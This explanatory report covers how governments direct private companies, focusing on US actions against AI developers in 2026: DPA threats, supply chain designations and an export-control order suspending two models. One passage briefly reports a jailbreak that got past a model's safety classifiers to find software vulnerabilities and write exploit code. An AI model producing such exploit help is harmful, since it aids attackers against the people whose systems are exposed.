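# State direction of private technology companies through orders, subsidies and investment, and its use on AI developers

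## What does it mean for a state to direct a private company?

A state directs a private company when it acts to make that particular company do, or not do, something the company would otherwise decide for itself. A government can order the company to act, pay it on conditions, or buy part of it. *State Capitalism in America* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traces the American version back through the company rescues of the 1970s to the Depression and the Second World War, when the US government in effect took over the economy. The report finds a new pattern since January 2025, in which the government bargains with single companies on individual terms without an economic crisis to explain it. Much of this concerns technology. In 2025 the government turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10 percent shareholding, brokered a sale of the video app TikTok,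 and used export controls to extract payments from the AI chip designer Nvidia. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company that trains AI models, to cut off access to two of them.

### Where direction begins and ends

Trade law distinguishes direction from milder kinds of influence. In 2005 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization ruled on what it means for a government to "direct" a private body, in a dispute over Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips. The US Commerce Department had concluded that the Korean government was responsible for the private bank loans that kept Hynix afloat. The Appellate Body held that a government directs a private body whenever it exercises authority over it. A command is sufficient but not necessary, and in some circumstances mere "guidance" qualifies. The Appellate Body expected most cases to involve a threat or an inducement.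 Policy pronouncements and encouragement are not enough by themselves, nor is an effect that is only a by-product of regulation.

The treaty concerns subsidies, so the ruling strictly covers only governments that make someone else provide the money, but its reasoning about refusals matters more widely. A Korean bank, KFB, had refused to join a refinancing scheme for Hynix's bonds, and Korea argued that such a bank could hardly have been directed. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that a government can direct a company even if the company disobeys. A refusal may be evidence that the government never exercised its authority, but a company can also defy a real instruction and take the consequences.

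General regulation falls outside the definition because it does not single out particular companies. For example, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes all producers of software, including AI systems, liable for harm without proof of fault (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*).

Ordinary procurement is not state direction either, as long as both sides are free to refuse the deal. US government bodies bought and used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, even in classified settings, on company terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. This was ordinary procurement until early 2026, when the Pentagon pushed back against the exclusions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* opens with this dispute.

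Nationalisation goes further than direction and transfers the company itself. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the traditional meaning as bringing private assets under state ownership. France did this in 1982 to the electronics group Thomson-Brandt. (Nuclear weapons, a favourite comparison among people who write about AI, are a poor example. The Manhattan Project was a government programme from its inception, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, so there was no private bomb-maker to take over.)

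Some recent writing uses "nationalisation" more broadly. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public contracts and export controls as nationalisation, and on that definition concludes that it has already begun. The Cairo Review calls much the same things "soft nationalization". Both describe something real, but the broad definition hides an important practical difference. A company under state direction keeps its own managers, who know the business better than any ministry and can resist, whereas a government that nationalises a company has to run it.

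### Three tools and three targets

A company that disobeys a state's order faces legal penalties. Grants, loans, contracts and cheap use of public computers can also come with conditions, which a company accepts because it wants the support. If the state owns shares, company law gives it a claim on profits (cash-flow rights) and some power over decisions (control rights). A government can have a lot of one and very little of the other. The extreme case is a golden share, a small or symbolic holding that carries a veto or a board seat.

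Governments use these tools to influence three kinds of company decision. The first is who owns the company or merges with it, as in the TikTok sale. The second is where it invests, as in the CHIPS Act, a 2022 US law that set aside roughly $52 billion for semiconductor plants on American soil. The third is how it behaves, meaning what it sells, to whom and when, as in the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

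In practice, governments often use one tool to obtain another. The Trump administration had the power to forbid a Japanese firm's takeover of U.S. Steel, and it required a golden share in the company as a condition of approval, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) notes that Intel granted the government a stake in return for exemptions from some of the conditions attached to its CHIPS Act subsidy.

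### What an AI developer is

An AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

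Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and sell remote access. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to a model running in a data centre, which returns the answer. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range from plain remote access (such as Claude 4), through remote access that lets users adapt the model (GPT-5), to downloadable weights (Meta's Llama 4, the Chinese DeepSeek R1) and finally models whose data and code are also public. A government can have a remotely served model switched off the same day by instructing one company, but published weights can spread across the world within hours, and nobody can recall the copies.

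Training and running models takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international oversight of the most advanced ("frontier") AI would need to watch five to ten companies. It adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods under international export control. Governments can therefore put pressure on the suppliers of computing power as well as on developers. Many developers rent their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, so an official who fails to persuade a developer can approach its cloud provider instead.

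Developers also differ in how far they depend on a state. Anthropic and OpenAI are private. A state-backed developer relies on a government for capital, computing power or contracts but is not wholly owned by it. Kalash's example is Sarvam AI in India, whose government supports domestic developers with public funds and computing power and may, by some reports, take a small stake in Sarvam in return. Gulf states fund AI from their sovereign wealth. A state-owned developer belongs to the government outright, so directing it is internal management. State-backed developers are the awkward case because the same official may be their investor, supplier and customer.

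### One demand, pursued three ways

Suppose a government wants a developer to hold back a finished model for two months while officials test how useful it would be to hackers.

A state can simply give a company an order. In the United States, officials could not base such an order on the federal scheme for new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets up a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That is half the time wanted, participation is voluntary, and under one clause the scheme does not authorise any compulsory licence. Other laws still apply, however, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable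 5* (2026) describes an export-control letter that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its newest models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such powers in this field. A government could impose our hypothetical delay in the same way, by sending the letter before the launch.

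A company that receives such a letter can comply while disputing it, as Anthropic did. Anthropic said the flaw that worried the government was narrow and that rival models could find the same software bugs. A company can also ask for a licence, offer a technical fix, or sue. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's notice of 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them.

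A government using money to direct a developer would offer something the developer wants, such as a large block of computing power, under a contract that forbids public release of a model until 60 days after state testers receive it. The company can decline, or it can sign and then examine whether the clause covers every model or only those trained on the state's computers. The state's influence depends on how much the developer needs the offer. A small company with one large public backer will probably wait the two months, while one with several private investors bidding for its shares may decide that the offer is not worth a lost quarter of sales.

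Ownership is the least certain of the three methods. A government with 5 percent of the votes can ask the directors to delay a launch, but they can refuse. Managers normally set launch dates, and directors can answer that they must consider the holders of the other 95 percent, for whom a delay means lost revenue. If the shares carry no votes, which is how Kalash thinks a state should hold them, the government has no formal say. A single golden share with a veto over releases would let it block the launch. The government's influence therefore depends far more on the terms attached to its shares than on the percentage it owns.

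Officials can also press companies informally, for example by telephone. By mid-2026, according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believed that the government expected early access to new models and constant consultation around launches, whether or not any rule required it. Suppose an official who can withhold an export licence or a contract politely asks a company to delay a launch by two months. Under the Hynix ruling, that request could well be direction even if it looks like encouragement on paper, depending on what both sides understood would happen if the company refused.

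### Why states do it

Rescue used to be the usual reason for a government to buy shares. Sancho (2026) found in *Equity Stakes* that state shareholdings jumped in 2009 with European bank restructuring, in 2019 with South African bailouts and in 2020 with the pandemic. In a rescue, the government plans to sell its shares later. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes the US government's controlling stake in General Motors as explicitly temporary, and Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, say the government sold its last shares around 2013. Sancho's crisis explanation does not fit 2025, when the United States, Britain, Brazil and China all bought into industries they considered strategic.

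National security explains many of the newer cases, because governments worry about losing access to advanced chips imported from Taiwan or rare earths imported from China. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the American deals for CFR, told Patterson and Mallaby that he looks for strategic importance and a shortage of private capital. It is easy to assert that private capital is short. When Hillman used that argument to defend stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, Mallaby replied that Google alone puts almost a billion dollars a year into the field.

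The security motive overlaps with the wish for a national champion, a company that the state favours so that it can compete with foreign rivals. CFR objects that the government may pick the wrong company and, by backing it, make it harder for a newcomer that would have done better to compete.

Some governments want a share of a company's profits. Donald Trump said that through a possible stake in OpenAI, "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (Stocklin, 2026, *America, the Hedge Fund*). The case for sharing profits is stronger when taxpayers carry a risk. In the 1980 Chrysler rescue, for example, the US government took warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) and made a good profit on them.

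Public safety is the reason for state direction most specific to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) warns that developers could build systems that nobody can control or that terrorists can use, and it rates lightly regulated private development as high-risk on both counts. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the more alarmed groups in the field, but a state might want the power to stop a launch even if it doesn't share the institute's forecast.

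These reasons conflict. A treasury that owns shares in an AI company gains when a model goes on sale early, while a safety agency may want the release delayed. Kalash worries that a state that owns part of an AI company will become less willing to investigate it.

### Five questions for any tool

CFR argues that most of the shareholdings the US government acquired in 2025 lack a sound legal basis, because the departments that bought them have no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies. MP Materials, a rare-earths miner in which the Defense Department invested $400 million, warned its shareholders that a court or a later government might treat the deal as void. This doubt weakens shareholding as a way to direct companies even if nobody sues, because a company that expects the government to lose in court has a reason to stall.

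A state may have the power to direct a company without knowing enough to use that power well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that so few firms build the most advanced systems that the law can keep track of them without a great increase in state capacity. But identifying the firms is easier than monitoring them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that the Defense Production Act, the 1950 American law for steering industry towards national defence, lets officials demand information for surveys of the industrial base but gives them no continuing channel for it and no clear way to check compliance. The Fable 5 dispute depended on this kind of knowledge. Anthropic said the government had misjudged a minor flaw, but Anthropic had a product to sell and the government gave no specifics in public, so outsiders cannot tell who was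 right.

A state's direction has an effect if the company does something it would not have done anyway. The export-control letter clearly had one, but other cases are less certain. OpenAI and its partners Oracle and SoftBank publicly credited Trump when they announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House. Thanking a president is easy, so it is weak evidence that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

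Government interventions differ in how easily they can be reversed. The government withdrew the Anthropic order in under three weeks but took about five years to end its investment in General Motors. Some steps cannot be reversed, such as letting a developer publish weights that later prove dangerous. A merger is also very hard to undo once the companies have combined their staff and systems.

CFR warns that ministers who can decide the fate of one company can also create fortunes overnight. It wants Congress to define the government's powers over companies and an independent agency to police them. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a decision among themselves in the Fable 5 affair, and it remained unclear who had the authority to hold a model back. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe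 releases through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts", but that this order had not come through such a process.

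## Can a government force an AI developer to supply or alter its model?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the 1950 Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models without restriction. Three days later the government instead tried to cut the company off from federal business. The government never issued the DPA order, so no court has decided whether the Act can force an AI developer to supply a model on the government's terms or alter one. Judges have ruled on how severely the government may penalize a developer that refuses, but they disagree.

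### What the DPA allows

Title I, one of the Act's three working parts, contains the power to compel. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides this power in two. First, the president can require a company to fill defence orders before all its other orders, which the Pentagon does regularly for both software and hardware. Second, the president can make a company accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. Presidents have otherwise rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have had little occasion to define its limits.

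The best-known recent use of Title I of the Defense Production Act is a poor test of whether it can compel an unwilling company. On 27 March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators, which a carmaker does not normally build. But GM was already preparing to build them with a small manufacturer called Ventec, and in April it signed a $489 million contract for 30,000. GM and the government had disagreed only about price and speed, and a company that objected to the order on principle would be a much harder case.

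Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their output in advance and pay for equipment in private factories. In 2020 the government paid makers of N95 masks to expand production, and officials have since used Title III funds to buy shares in companies. They could offer an AI developer money to build a military model, but the developer could turn it down.

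Title VII lets officials demand information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used this power to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Republicans had called the reporting duty "overreach", as Rozenshtein notes, although a Title I order would have been far more coercive. The 2023 order still makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all.

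### The dispute of February 2026

Much of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the Northern District of California. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms set two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic could not see what the military asked its government version of Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

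In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

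Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of certain federal contracts, or he might invoke the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

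On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man invoked the DPA, though Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

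Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater", a view one might expect from a competitor. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. So Anthropic did not give in to the ultimatum, but the Pentagon had other suppliers.

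### What a DPA order could have demanded

Had Hegseth gone ahead with the DPA, the legality of his order would have depended on what he asked for.

An order to serve the Pentagon first would have had the strongest legal basis. Officials would have received the same Claude as everyone else, only ahead of other customers when computing power was short. Title I provides for this almost word for word, which also satisfies the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear language from Congress before they read a vast power into a vague statute. The First Amendment's protection of free speech would hardly matter either, because filling one customer's order before another's expresses no opinion. But the Pentagon did not need this order, because it already had Claude and was complaining about the terms.

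Suppose instead that Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits. The government could argue that this is the same product under different contract terms. Anthropic could answer that it offers Claude to nobody on those terms, so the government is demanding something new. Both sides have some support in the law. Title I gives the president very broad power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. But unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

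Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably tilts this question towards the government. The facts in the California record may also help the government. If the limits exist only on paper, removing them doesn't change the software, which makes it harder to call the result a new product.

The major questions doctrine would help Anthropic somewhat. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress plainly wrote the Defense Production Act (DPA) to direct industry, so a judge could not treat compulsion as an unexpected reading of the text. A free speech objection looks weaker still, because a contract clause governs what the customer does. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term as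 a contracting position rather than as speech. That case concerned a different statute, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a DPA order.

An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The Pentagon might want one because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and waiving contract terms would not change that. According to the Northern District of California, developers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, which looks very much like making a product it does not sell. Some federal agencies have read the DPA to cover such products, and the ventilator order is consistent with that reading. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, objects that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly and did not. The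 government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. A court applying the major questions doctrine might well find that definition too weak to support the order.

The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, saying the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. The Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly grants a power to compel, so the Pentagon would start from a better legal position than the FBI did.

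The First Amendment matters most when the government orders a developer to retrain its model. If training a model to refuse certain requests is an editorial choice, forced retraining compels the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Nobody knows yet whether it covers training a language model. Forced retraining also faces a practical obstacle that no court can remove, because officials would need the company's own researchers to do the work and would find it hard to tell whether they were doing their best.

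Defying a DPA order is a crime, so a developer that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order within days. Before the deadline, Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change behaviour, but it did not change Anthropic's.

### Two supply chain laws

A supply chain risk designation stops certain federal buyers and their contractors from using a company's products, but it does not require the company to do anything. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes in early March, which split the litigation.

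Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code in a globalised technology industry. It covers national security systems and defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting them. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and covers federal information technology more widely. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and adds the catch-all "otherwise manipulate" to the listed acts. Legal challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco over the older statute and the two social media announcements, and one in Washington over the newer statute.

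In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the designation and both announcements on 26 March, and on 27 August she gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors all business with Anthropic. The government's whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memo dated one working day after Hegseth announced it. The memo was written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Amodei, although Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government backed away from that claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military had deployed them. Lin concluded that the 3252 statute is aimed at covert sabotage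 and does not cover open stubbornness about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and had done so without first giving it notice and a hearing. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the 4713 exclusion while the case went on, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. At the hearing on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that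 the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen Henderson, openly criticised Hegseth. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting.

The 4713 exclusion therefore still stands, but the 3252 designation does not. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

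### An unreliable supplier or a punished critic?

The government's case starts from a commander's need to know that a tool will work. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values, which the company calls a constitution, and nobody can fully predict how a model trained this way will act in an untested situation. The D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Michael told the court in California that Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its two lines. Then, during an overseas operation, an Anthropic executive talking to a software contractor questioned the use of Claude. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might build its own moral objections into the next version without telling anyone. The government argued that ending the contract would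 not have been enough, because Claude could return to the military inside other contractors' products.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, states the principle more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool on which missions depend. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use Claude.

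Anthropic's case rests on how the government behaved. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for about two years and had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute became public. When Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions, they attacked the company's politics and its "arrogance". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. Officials would be unlikely to do this with a company they suspected of planning sabotage. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The damage went well beyond military sales. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the full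 sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

The incidents behind the government's case look weaker in the California record. The blocked requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The executive's question about the military operation led to no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The fear of sabotage therefore seems poorly supported. The worry about unpredictable models is more reasonable, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so unpredictability is a poor reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

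The two rulings can coexist as readings of two statutes, since one statute covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, a far wider category than the hostile saboteur covered by the other. Their constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted largely because of what Anthropic had said in public, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The courts also differ on fair procedure. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that the Pentagon promptly notified Anthropic and then gave it a chance to object. Lin wanted that chance to come before the government acted. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling on the Chinese company Hesai, which required notice before the government labels a firm a security risk, unless officials can show real urgency.

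If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government will be able to put strong pressure on AI developers without a DPA order. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, similarly warns of uncertainty for every contractor in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A developer that wants to limit military uses of its model would have to risk losing its sales to the Pentagon and to contractors for Pentagon work. Anthropic could bear that risk because it had many other customers, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably accept the government's terms.

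### Seizure without a statute

A president might also try to seize a developer's offices and data centres without authority from a statute. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills this way in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills, and their existing managers went on running them for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this. It held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution itself, and that command of the armed forces did not entitle him to seize private property at home to keep production going. At the time, the DPA included a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government had considered it too slow. Congress let that part of the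 Act lapse in 1953.

Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who ordered a developer to serve the Pentagon first would be in the strongest position. The power to force retraining depends on whether the DPA covers it, and if it does not, a claim of wartime necessity is unlikely to provide that power.

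Anthropic cited *Youngstown* in challenging Trump's instruction that every agency stop using Claude. The Northern District of California accepted the company's other arguments but rejected this one, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his authority. *Youngstown* therefore protects a developer well against a president who tries to take its property without a statute, but poorly against one who tells agencies to stop buying its products. Even if a statute authorizes the taking, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading AI developer.

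## Can a government stop an AI developer from releasing a model?

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in a single evening, three days after their release. It used export control law, which was designed for goods and know-how that leave the country. No court has ruled on whether that law covers a model people use over the internet. Later the same month, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request.

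### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An exporter has to work out whether its item is on the control list and whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use calls for a licence. If a licence is required, the exporter must get it from BIS before exporting. Wilful violations are a crime, as the Justice Department notes in a court complaint.

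Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in California explains such technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats the conversation as an export to China (a "deemed export"), and their employer may need a licence.

Most export controls are public rules that bind everyone who sells an item. But BIS can also write privately to one company to tell it that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent these "is-informed letters" to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about named Chinese customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The government doesn't publish the letters, though public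 restrictions often follow them.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary early access. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press reports that both a shelved draft from May and the final text ruled out compulsory licences. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise classified tests of how well models can hack, and to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The government therefore had no procedure for voluntary testing until August.

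Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, which are small AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners, who use it to find and fix security flaws in software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. The administration says Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

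On Friday 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving two of its AI models to any "foreign person", anywhere, until further notice. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

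Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now supply the model without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic made Fable available again the next day.

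In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.

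It is hard to tell how much the order improved safety. Anthropic found that every older model of its own and every rival model it tested could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and weaker models. If that is right, the order withheld something any hacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report can check. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Lutnick offered only a general explanation in public. Bove (2026) quotes him as writing that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

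### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk of them reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

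Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign spies, but it has doubts about almost everything else.

A model may not be a controlled item. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration decided not to enforce, covered a model's weights but did not mention the model itself. Commerce could argue that a model is "technology", but that term means information needed to make or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item.

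Remote access is a bigger difficulty. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and the customer receives only the answer. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, though a legislator might equally support it just to settle a dispute about the existing law.

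The government's best answer is probably the deemed export. If an engineer who explains a controlled technique to a foreigner has exported it, then perhaps a company whose model explains the same technique has too. Reddie, who directs a security research group at Berkeley, sets out this argument but considers it debatable whether existing law supports it. Even if it does, the argument fits dangerous answers much better than the whole service, and Lutnick's letter covered even harmless uses, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

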